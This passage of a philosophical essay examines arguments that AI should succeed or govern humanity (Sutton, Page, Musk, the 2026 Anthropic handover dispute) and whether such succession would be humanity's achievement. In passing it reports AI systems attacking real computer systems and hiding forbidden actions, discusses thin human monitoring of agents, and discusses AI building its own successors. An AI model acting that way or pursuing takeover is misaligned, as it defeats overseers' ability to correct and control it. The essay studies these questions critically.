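The cosmologist Martin Rees holds a similar view, with a condition. Faggella, in *Martin Rees*, introduces him as believing that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, intelligently designed form of it. The episode's title adds that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. This condition would address Penrose's fear that insentient robots might end up ruling the planet if we could tell whether a machine is conscious, but there is currently no accepted test. Consciousness also isn't enough by itself, since a conscious being may be cruel.

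Someone who takes this standard seriously has a strong reason to go slowly. If the goal is to be succeeded by something better, handing the world to something worse would be a disaster, and probably a permanent one. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable gives no such reason for caution. Both men may look forward to a future run by AI, but Faggella's argument is a stronger objection to a laboratory rushing to release its next model.

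### What Larry Page is supposed to have said

The most famous successionist is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, though the public knows his views mainly from other people. Tegmark, who heard Page argue with Elon Musk at a party, reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page said digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly turn out well if people leave digital minds free.

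Musk gave a harsher account under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a speciesist. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the exchange to a 2015 meeting and adds that, according to Musk, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia.

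Musk's testimony may be unreliable, because he was describing a conversation more than ten years old with a man who, he said, refused to speak to him again after he recruited a leading researcher from Google. He also told the court that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist, which helped his case by supporting his claim that he had founded it as a charity to counter Google. Tegmark's version makes it likely that Page did defend digital life as our successor. It is much less certain that he was content for it to kill everyone, because an optimist who expects utopia may brush aside a question about extinction without thinking about it for long.

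If Musk's account is accurate, Page accepted even Future C, because he thought that as long as intelligence survived, it didn't matter who had made it or what happened to its makers.

### Musk's bootloader

Six months after that testimony, people were calling Musk a successionist too. In October 2026, he replied to a user who recalled that he had been talking about superintelligence in 2014. Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader.

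Torres collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post as saying that we are building a successor species. Others found it less enthusiastic. Teslo thinks Musk has accepted a possibility he used to fight. Parekh (2026) puts him among the "resigned" in a survey, published in *AI*, of who wants AI to be in charge.

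One could also read the post as a conditional claim that if humans are only a bootloader, reaching the stars through their machines is the best result they can hope for. Musk didn't say what would happen to humans. He has recently repeated his old prediction that people will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives. That is closer to Future A, where humans live well but no longer make the decisions, than to extinction. He has also backed brain implants to help people keep up with the machines, and in court he described their aim as "AI-human symbiosis", which would be a form of transformation.

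Marcus's reading therefore goes beyond the words of the post. But "resigned" doesn't quite fit either, because resigned people don't usually call the outcome a great success. Musk seems to find some glory in humanity starting the process, and to that extent he shares Sutton's pride, but he doesn't say that humans would author what came next.

The table compares these positions by which premises they take from the argument from achievement. Premise 1 is about the achievement itself, and premise 2 is about continuing human authorship.

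| Defender | Ground for succession | Must humans disappear? | Premises used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | A new stage of the universe, and inevitable | No | 1, and loosely 2 |
| Davis | Humanity's purpose | Yes, on Teslo's reading | 1 |
| Faggella | The successor's greater worth | No | None |
| Rees | The next form of life, if conscious | Not necessarily | None |
| Page, as others report him | Digital life matters in its own right | No, but acceptable in Musk's account | None |
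| Musk's 2026 post | Success for a species that starts something greater | He doesn't say | Perhaps 1 |

### The handover dispute of 2026

The argument that reached the newspapers in November 2026 was about handover, which the essayist Scott Alexander had tried to separate from succession a month earlier in *Against Against Handover*. As Parekh summarises his definitions, successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think the best way to serve those interests may be to put aligned AIs in charge, meaning AIs that have the goals people intended. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

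He described several versions of it. Teslo understands him to favour the one he calls "God", in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She wonders how anyone could establish that an AI is fully aligned. Alexander wrote in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". A humanist could reply that people who live under a benevolent ruler they can never overrule are also in much the same position as children.

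Handoverists can admit that the future would no longer be ours and still prefer it, because they expect people to live longer and better in it. Refuting the mind children argument would therefore not weaken their case.

Nobody knows how many people defend succession. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published the essay, and the figure seems to rest on conversations there, not on a survey. "Some version" covers people who are merely resigned to handover. In December, Williams repeated the figure as the share of the community that supports handover, which is a stronger claim.

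The evidence about the public is firmer. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI developers describe as utopias. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that respondents did not find these futures desirable.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Their usual example was the self-driving car. They argued that once statistics show it is safer than a human driver, insisting on driving yourself makes little sense, and that the same will be true of curing diseases and preventing disasters.

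Mills also reviewed past statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. An old company slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Mills also quoted him as saying that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

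Amodei replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He made a comparison with autocracy, arguing that even if a dictator might decide things faster, that would not justify giving up self-government. He also accused the report of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposed the first and thought the second was often desirable, though he wanted humans to supervise AI systems when they help build their successors.

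Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta had said that nobody should accept it. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei complained that other executives repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit the distinction he drew, since a city that lets AI drive its ambulances can take the task back. But the remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with it, because an AI system that decides what people's work is worth is doing a good part of a government's job, even if it uses human values. He had offered this only as one possible arrangement.

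Williams doesn't believe the disavowal. He thinks one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Parekh, for example, lists the co-founder Tom Brown as someone who expects a "handoff". Such statements are good evidence of what people at the company think, but weaker evidence of what Amodei thinks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the disavowal with Amodei's other public statements and found that it matched them.

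But Mowshowitz also thinks that Amodei's sincerity gives little assurance that humans will stay in charge. Every plan Mowshowitz knows of for building superintelligence and keeping humans in charge is either unstable or worse than handover. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has proposed using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that trustworthy ones stay ahead of dangerous ones and people stay in control. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but points out that it would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. The only way Mowshowitz sees to avoid handover is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, a company that sincerely opposes handover could still cause it by building superintelligence.

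The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes a different complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the principles it gives Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers, and nobody asked them whether Claude should exist. In September Amodei told CBS that he was open to some kind of joint governance by democratic countries, which he said would take years, but he has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

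Lovely has a stronger complaint about AI than one could make about electricity, which nobody voted on either, because on his account Amodei pursued the technology while believing that it threatened human extinction. Few inventors have thought that of their inventions. Lovely's complaint is also the closest to the humanist's, because people who may adjust a project but not refuse it have only part of the control over their future that the humanist wants to protect.

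### Does succession appeal because it comforts?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, a critic of succession, tries to explain its appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, because people who admire the technology or work on it also suspect that it may end badly for them. An ideology that removes this tension spreads more easily than others. Successionism removes it by making humanity's replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable instead of catastrophic. Kulveit's argument is mostly about this mechanism, and he expects cultural evolution to produce such ideologies even if nobody sets out to invent one.

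The explanation fits some of the evidence. An engineer who believes succession is inevitable need not feel guilty about working on it, and one who believes it is heroic can feel proud. The explanation would also account for why people inside the laboratories were more sympathetic to handover than people outside, if Teslo's estimate is roughly right. But insiders might be more sympathetic because they know more about what is coming, or because people who dislike the idea don't apply for the jobs. And the employee who told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome doesn't sound as if his distress has gone away.

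Kulveit's mechanism also explains the spread of successionism better than its origin. Moravec set out the main ideas in 1978, when computers could barely steer a cart across a room and hardly anyone worried about AI, so he had no distress of this sort to relieve.

Fully explaining why people hold a belief would not show that the belief is false. A patient may be convinced that her tumour is benign because she can't bear to think otherwise, and the biopsy may prove her right. But because her confidence comes from fear, it is poor evidence about the tumour. Similarly, if many people at AI companies believe in succession because it comforts them, their number is poor evidence about whether succession would be good, and Sutton's and Faggella's arguments still need an answer.

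The same reasoning applies to humanism. People have obvious motives for believing that humans should stay in charge, including fear of death, attachment to their own group and the pleasure of feeling important. Some also have religious reasons. Mills reports that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A critic could explain humanists' convictions by any of these motives, as Kulveit explains those of successionists, but would still have to show that humans have no good reason to want to govern themselves.

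## Is building a superior mind an achievement, and is it humanity's?

Sutton's appeal to pride rests on the achievement claim, that building a superior mind would be a great achievement and that it would be humanity's own. One half could be true without the other. The *Divine Comedy* is a great achievement, but it is Dante's, and Florence, which had exiled him, can hardly take credit for it. A successionist therefore has to show both that making a superintelligence is an achievement and that the achievement belongs to everyone, not only to the companies that make it.

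### What counts as an achievement

In an influential theory set out in her book *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. Her later essay *Failure* illustrates both conditions. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top isn't, because the passenger does nothing difficult. Charlie, who has never played golf, swings wildly in the wrong direction, and a bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole. However hard he swung, the hole-in-one isn't his achievement, because he didn't bring it about competently.

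Competence means, roughly, knowing what you are doing. According to von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016), Bradford's test is whether you have enough justified true beliefs about how your actions cause the result. A belief counts for more if it covers more of the causal chain. How much you need to know depends on the activity. Building a robot competently takes a lot of knowledge, but you can tie your shoes competently while knowing very little about knots.

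The theory doesn't require a goal. Bradford tells a partly fictional story in which Alexander Graham Bell tries to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother and invents the telephone instead. The telephone was still his achievement, even though he wasn't trying to make it. A laboratory that wanted a better office assistant and ended up with a superintelligence could have achieved something in the same way.

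Bradford also thinks an achievement's product doesn't have to be good. She thinks an art theft can clearly be an achievement, and she sees no way to count small wrongs like this one while excluding enormous ones. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, count only results that are good or at least neutral, because they think of achievements as things that deserve praise. The two theories therefore disagree about Future C, where the AI systems kill everyone. Only Bradford's allows that the engineers' work could still be a great achievement, though one nobody should want.

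### Making something you can't explain

Building a superintelligence would certainly be difficult, as researchers have been working towards it since the 1950s. The engineers' competence is harder to establish, because they design only the training procedure. That procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can yet fully explain what those numbers do.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, have tried to find out. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain a network completely, by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that the team had moved away from this aim, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and practical help had become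 more urgent. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team had to work out why. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The makers of these systems sometimes have to investigate their own product to learn why it did something. Comparing them with people in older trades makes it easier to judge whether they still know what they are doing.

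Breeders turned wolves into greyhounds and dachshunds without knowing that genes existed. They knew that puppies take after their parents, and they chose which dogs to mate. In 1909 Paul Ehrlich's laboratory found the first effective drug for syphilis by testing hundreds of arsenic compounds, and chemists didn't settle the drug's structure until 2005. Both look like achievements, and the drug was a great one. Ehrlich's team didn't understand how the drug worked, but they knew how to make the compounds, test them on infected animals and recognise a cure.

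AI companies have this kind of understanding. They know which changes to training usually make a model more capable, and several have made stronger models year after year, which doesn't happen by luck. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, would base competence on a person's capacities instead of her beliefs, and the companies meet that standard even more clearly.

An engineer who designs a bridge understands much more than someone who screens drugs. She can say what load each cable carries and what will happen if one snaps. Perhaps building a mind should be classed with building bridges and robots, not with drug screening. Bradford's theory doesn't settle this, because the knowledge it requires depends on how one classifies the activity. The laboratories' work can be described as training networks, which they know a great deal about, or as designing minds, which they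 know very little about. Von Kriegstein makes a similar complaint about Bradford's treatment of difficulty.

But the engineer's standard seems too high. Medieval masons had no theory of structures, which made their work more dangerous, and the vaults at Beauvais collapsed in 1284. We still count the cathedrals that stand as the masons' own achievements.

The laboratories' ignorance matters more once we specify what they would have achieved. Ehrlich's team could see whether a rabbit recovered, and a laboratory can similarly check whether its system solves hard problems, because people can often verify solutions they could not have found. It is much harder to check how the system would treat people once it was in charge. Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less than they used to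 from reading what a model writes.

The makers might therefore competently produce a mind cleverer than ours that was kind only by luck. They would have achieved its intelligence but not its kindness, which would be a fluke like Charlie's hole-in-one. In Future A, where humans live well under AI rule, the kindness people were most grateful for might be due to chance.

### How much of the work is still human

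*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes Claude, briefly describes how the company has built its models over time. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code. Then they began copying snippets from chatbots, and later they let AI agents edit whole files. Now the agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025.

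Lines of code are a poor measure of who did the work, since writing out a solution can be the easy part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, provides a better measure. It grades tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without any human involvement. By August, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026). In February the share had been close to zero. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in about 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

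*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded them. It would have been better for someone other than Claude to do the grading. A share of tasks also doesn't show which tasks mattered most, and a person who chose the year's main line of research may have contributed more than an agent that fixed a thousand bugs. But the share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and that rise is too large for these problems to explain away.

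Human supervision is also limited. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. Automated monitors pick out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. People still decide what the agents should work on, but nobody could read most of what the agents do.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this to go further. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes him as writing that, in the near future, each version of Claude could come from the version before it "without human involvement". Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

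### Whether the credit passes back

Danaher and Nyholm call the loss of human achievement to machines an "achievement gap". They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person's own actions caused it, how much effort or time she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. Automation tends to weaken all of these except the last. People who maintain the machines become like a musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but isn't the performance. People who take instructions from a machine, such as warehouse workers following a route planned by an algorithm, lose still more, because they have no chance to work independently or creatively. Their loss resembles the one the humanist fears, since in both cases a machine makes the decisions. People who make the plans that machines carry out, such as a car designer whose blueprints go to a robot factory, keep the most achievement.

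Even the people who design a program can lose credit for what it achieves. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 with moves that surprised its makers. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the programmers created AlphaGo but were not, in any meaningful sense, responsible for its winning moves.

A successionist can answer that the credit belongs to whoever built the machine. The programmers built the system that found the moves, which was arguably harder than finding them. By the same reasoning, building a system that builds a superintelligence would be even more impressive than building the superintelligence by hand. Danaher and Nyholm consider a related suggestion, that credit belongs to whole teams, since many of history's great achievements were collective. They doubt that this will console people whom automation has left with only a minor role in the team.

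The successionist's answer works well while people direct the project. An architect lays no bricks, but the house is her achievement because she decided what it would be and could make the builders redo a wall. Anthropic's researchers are still in something like her position. But if a laboratory builds a system about as clever as its staff, and that system designs a better one without them, and so on for twenty generations, the staff come to resemble the architect's old teacher, who can be proud of having taught her but didn't design her houses. The humans themselves would have built a mind about equal to their own, not the superior one that the achievement claim was about.

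Some of the achievement may belong to the machines. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that AlphaGo's victory already met Bradford's conditions and that the achievement was AlphaGo's own. Karlan doubts this, because Go was not obviously difficult for a program that could play millions of games in the time a person plays a few hundred, and because AlphaGo probably had no beliefs and no reasons to act on. Even if Karlan is right, the credit doesn't automatically go to humans, because some results, such as a lottery win, are nobody's achievement.

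Successionists can't easily take Karlan's side about superintelligence. Most of them would leave the world to it because they expect it to be a mind in its own right, and a mind fit to inherit the world is surely able to do something difficult and understand how it did it. The fitter it is to inherit the world, the more of the credit for its successors belongs to it. Humans would keep considerable credit for starting the process, but Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader would describe their part better than calling superintelligence humanity's greatest work.

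### When a group acts as one

If people stay in charge, the achievement will be human, but it may still not be humanity's. In their book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents "over and above" the people in them, as LSE (2011) puts it in a summary of the book. An agent has goals and beliefs and acts on them fairly consistently. A crowd leaving a stadium isn't an agent, although everyone in it is heading for the exit.

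A group needs some organisation to be an agent, because simply counting its members' opinions can produce a contradiction. For example, a committee of three might have to decide whether to build a superintelligence. All three agree that they should build it only if it would be both safe and very beneficial.

| | Is it safe? | Is it very beneficial? | Should we build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
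| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. The committee could avoid this by voting only on safety and benefit and accepting whatever follows. It would then decide to build, although two of its three members oppose building. List and Pettit treat such a group as an agent in its own right because its decisions can differ from what most of its members think.

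Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency. The group pursues its purposes flexibly, its members go along with it, they authorise a voice to speak for it, they construct that voice, and the group can commit itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have all five, and so does the United States. Humanity has no authorised voice and no way to commit itself. Sutton also holds that no organisation speaks for humanity, and he argues that this makes succession inevitable. But if nobody can act for humanity, humanity as a whole isn't building anything, so Sutton's reason for expecting succession is also a reason not to call it humanity's act.

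A successionist may fairly point out that humanity wasn't a group agent when it abolished slavery either, yet humanists give it the credit for that. But abolition took rebellions, petitions, elections and wars in many countries, and enslaved people themselves did much to bring it about, whereas only a handful of companies are trying to build superintelligence.

### Contributing, authorising and being affected

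People can also have looser connections with a project. They can contribute to it or authorise it, or it can merely affect them.

A great many people have contributed to AI, because companies could not have built their models without training them on enormous amounts of human writing. But someone can contribute without taking part. Thousands of volunteers took part in making the *Oxford English Dictionary* by posting in quotations on slips of paper. The dictionary quotes Shakespeare more than any other writer, but it isn't his achievement, because he never knew about it. Most people whose writing went into a language model also contributed without taking part, although many of them are alive and some have sued the companies that used their work.

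One can still regard a language model as a monument to everyone who ever wrote anything, just as the dictionary is a monument to the speakers of English. On this view, the achievement depends on what humanity wrote, but humanity as a whole did not achieve it.

People who authorise a project have a closer connection with it. Voters can authorise a bridge by electing a government that promises to build it. List and Pettit allow that someone can belong to a group agent by authorising it to act for her, even if she plays no active part. Being affected by a project gives people no credit for it. A dam affects everyone downstream, which may entitle them to a say in whether it is built, but doesn't make it their achievement.

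### The Moon landing

The Moon landing is the successionist's best precedent. About 400,000 people worked on one country's programme, and people everywhere treat the result as something humanity did. The plaque the astronauts left reads "We came in peace for all mankind". Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote that AlphaGo's victory "did not feel like a win for humanity" in the way the first steps on the Moon had.

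The Moon landing had more authority behind it than a private company's project would. An elected Congress paid for it, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both the United States and the Soviet Union had joined, describes astronauts as "envoys of mankind". The treaty didn't call for a Moon landing, but it gave the astronauts some standing to represent the rest of us.

Authority can't be the whole explanation, though, because few of the people who felt proud in 1969 had heard of the treaty, and the programme wasn't popular even in the United States. The historian Roger Launius found that through most of the 1960s, except in a poll at the time of the landing, a majority of Americans did not think it was worth the money. People in other countries had no vote on the programme, and those who felt it was theirs mostly came to feel that way after it succeeded. This was easy because it had cost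 them nothing and taken nothing away from them.

Superintelligence might win people over in the same way if it cured their diseases. Similarly, in law, if an agent buys a house for a client without permission, the client can make the purchase her own by approving it afterwards, provided she knows the important facts. But her approval means something only because she could have refused. In Future C nobody would be left to approve. People in Future A would have no power to undo the arrangement, so their gratitude would show that they were content, not that the project had been theirs.

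### What people say they want

A poll published in October 2025 gives some idea of whether people would authorise the project now. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released it with the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Of the 2,000 American adults polled about "superhuman AI", 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it before proving it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

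The institute was campaigning for the ban, so another pollster might have worded the questions differently and found less opposition. The 64 per cent also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it only once someone had proved it safe. No company can provide that proof while its own researchers cannot fully explain how its models work.

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, headed its October 2026 poll "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". This is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want superintelligence eventually. But it fits the dislike of AI developers' utopias that Blue Rose Research found.

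All these polls are of Americans, about 4 per cent of humanity. Even a worldwide poll couldn't authorise the project by itself. As in the committee of three, each reason for building something can have majority support even when most people oppose building it. But polls can show that authorisation is missing. If most people in the leading companies' home country want them to wait or stop, the companies can hardly claim to be acting for humanity. They might still make something great, but it would be their own achievement, as the *Divine Comedy* is Dante's.

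### The last great work

An achievement that belonged to everyone might still be a mistake if it were humanity's last. Great achievements usually make others possible, as calculus did for physics and engineering. After a superintelligence, machines would make the discoveries instead of people.

Karlan examines several versions of this worry, starting with the Go champion Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019 because he had met "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan thinks losing the top spot matters little. Nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt's running because a fighter jet is faster, and chess has become more popular than ever even though programs have dominated it for more than twenty years.

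Karlan takes displacement, in which people stop doing the work, more seriously. Working out the shape of a protein used to take great skill, and universities paid biologists to do it because the answers were useful. Now that DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes, people could still learn the skill as a kind of game, but universities would have little reason to pay them for it. Karlan grants that building such systems is almost certainly an achievement. But if they made all the discoveries in a science, the only work left for people might be looking after the systems.

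How much human achievement would end depends on the future. In Futures B and C it stops because there are no more humans. In Future A people could still run marathons, bake soufflés and learn languages, all of which are on Bradford's list of achievements and would be as difficult as ever. But they would lose the chance to be first to an important discovery, and they would lose achievements like abolishing slavery or founding a democracy, because they would no longer decide how the world was run. The machines might do greater things, but those would make up for the loss only if the value claim is true or if humans could somehow still be credited with them.

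A successionist can reply that a great work is no less great for being the last. *Falstaff* was Verdi's final opera, and nobody thinks less of it for that. Bradford's theory supports the reply, because difficulty and competence depend on how a work was made, which later events can't change. But *Falstaff* came last because Verdi was nearly eighty, and it didn't stop anyone else from writing operas. If finishing it had meant that no human would ever compose again, it would have been just as good an opera, but Verdi would have had a strong reason to leave it unfinished.

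## Do humans remain the authors of what their successors do?

Even if building a superintelligence were humanity's own achievement, that work would end once the machines took charge, and the future would go on long after that. According to the authorship claim, whatever the successors did in this later period would still count as humanity's work, so if they cured ageing or settled another galaxy, we would in a sense have done it.

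Authorship can mean two things here. Founding authorship means having made something, or having set its first aims, so that later events follow from what you did. Continuing authorship means still being able to decide, revise and refuse as events unfold. Most authors have both while they are working, so people easily overlook that an author can lose one and keep the other.

### Novelists and teachers

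Arthur Conan Doyle invented Sherlock Holmes, killed him off in 1893, and brought him back ten years later. Since Conan Doyle died in 1930, other writers have written more Holmes stories, and in one series of films Holmes fights the Nazis. None of these stories would exist without Conan Doyle, but nobody counts them among his works, because he didn't decide what happens in them and can't object to it.

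A successionist might compare a superintelligence with a character in an unfinished novel. Novelists often say that their characters surprise them, and the surprises are still the novelist's work. But the novelist can cross out anything a character does. If a character could take the pen and finish the book, the rest would be the character's work.

Teachers have less control than novelists from the start. Aristotle spent about twenty years in Plato's school and then rejected Plato's theory of Forms. Plato deserves some credit for Aristotle, but he didn't write the *Metaphysics*, which attacks one of his central ideas. A pupil surpasses his teacher by thinking of things the teacher didn't, so the teacher has the weakest claim to the work that makes the pupil great. Similarly, of all a superintelligence's work, humans would have the weakest claim to the discoveries that no human could have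 made.

### The earth belongs to the living

The framers of a constitution are a closer match for the makers of a superintelligence, because the order they set up goes on governing people after the framers die. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He answered that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it yields but don't own it outright. He argued that if Louis XV's generation had borrowed from the moneylenders of Genoa to eat, drink and be merry, the next generation of French people would owe the lenders nothing.

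He worked out how long a generation's decisions could last. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under nineteen years. After that, most of the people who had agreed to a law would be gone. He concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

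Jefferson thought the power to repeal what they dislike gives later generations much less freedom than critics might claim. He argued that the people cannot assemble themselves, factions take over their councils, and bribery corrupts their representatives, so a bad law may survive even though most people oppose it.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied the following February that a government that kept expiring would breed factions and might leave the country with no government. He also thought that because nature gives each generation only the bare earth, people who benefit from what their ancestors added to it owe them something in return. A debt taken on to repel an invader, for example, benefits the grandchildren too. Madison thought that people tacitly consent to an established constitution if they don't object to it.

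Jefferson thought a power to repeal an inherited order was not enough to make it legitimate, but Madison thought it was enough if silence counted as consent. In Future A, where humans live well but can't overrule the AI, they have no power of repeal, so their silence would not show consent. Madison's point about benefits is more useful to a defender of Future A. People there would inherit cures and wealth, and perhaps they would owe it to the founders to accept the order that came with them. But Madison was writing about debts, which a nation can finish paying, and he insisted that the burden must not exceed the benefit. People in Future A could never fulfill their obligation, and they couldn't renegotiate it if they came to think the burden too great.

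Founding authorship would also belong to fewer people than the word "humanity" suggests. A woman born in Future A in 2090 would have had no part in founding it. Americans born in 1990 didn't write their Constitution either, but Americans have amended it 27 times and can do so again, which does much to make it theirs. Over several generations, an order remains people's own mainly through continuing authorship.

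The founders of Future A might also decide very little. The American framers at least wrote down how laws would pass and what the government could not do. In Teslo's description of the version of handover that Alexander calls "God", people would choose the ruler and leave everything else to it.

Successionists can also use Jefferson's principle. If superintelligent minds are among the living, humans have no more right to bind them than Louis XV had to bind his successors. This is a good argument for letting the machines decide for themselves, but it undermines the authorship claim. Jefferson thought generations stand to one another as independent nations do, and no nation is the author of what another independent nation does.

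### Free heirs or instruments

Sutton and Hanson hope for more than better tools. They want heirs, minds with ideas of their own that will outgrow ours. This creates a dilemma for anyone who also wants the heirs' deeds to be ours:

1. What the successors do is either up to them or settled by what humans chose for them.
2. If it is up to them, their deeds are their own and humans are not the authors.
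3. If humans have settled it, the deeds are ours, but the successors are our instruments and not free heirs.
4. The authorship claim, as successionists use it, needs free heirs whose deeds are ours.
5. So the authorship claim fails.

The law applies something like premises 2 and 3 when it decides who has killed somebody. It holds the person who started things responsible for what a second person then does only when the second person is an instrument. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of Simon Kennedy, who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The man had made a free and informed choice, so the law did not treat the injection as Kennedy's act. But if a poisoner sends a small child to deliver the poison, the law treats the killing as the poisoner's act, because the child doesn't understand what he is carrying.

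Premise 4 fits what Sutton says. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and "celebrate their achievements", or to be horrified because they are not us. If AIs are free heirs, he is right to call the achievements theirs. He also expects children to go on developing values that seem strange to their parents. We can choose whom to identify with, as football fans do when they say "we won", but this doesn't make the achievements ours, just as the fans didn't score the goals. Sutton may not mind this, since he could base his case on kinship instead of authorship.

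A successionist could instead give up the idea of free heirs and accept that the machines would be instruments carrying out a human plan. Humans would then author the future in a strong sense, but only the few who wrote the plan would do so. Everyone born later would live under their instructions, which is the kind of rule by the dead that Jefferson opposed.

Premise 1 is the easiest to attack, because a free choice can still depend heavily on a character that other people helped to form. A choice may therefore be both "up to them" and "settled by us". The best answers to the dilemma all start from this point.

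### Degrees, upbringing and shared work

A defender can say that authorship comes in degrees. Ezra Pound cut T. S. Eliot's draft of *The Waste Land* roughly in half, which gives him some share in the poem, although Eliot is its author. The makers of a superintelligence could likewise have some share in what it does. This is surely right, but it weakens the conclusion from "the future is still ours" to "the future is partly ours". How comforting that is depends on how large our share is and whether it lasts.

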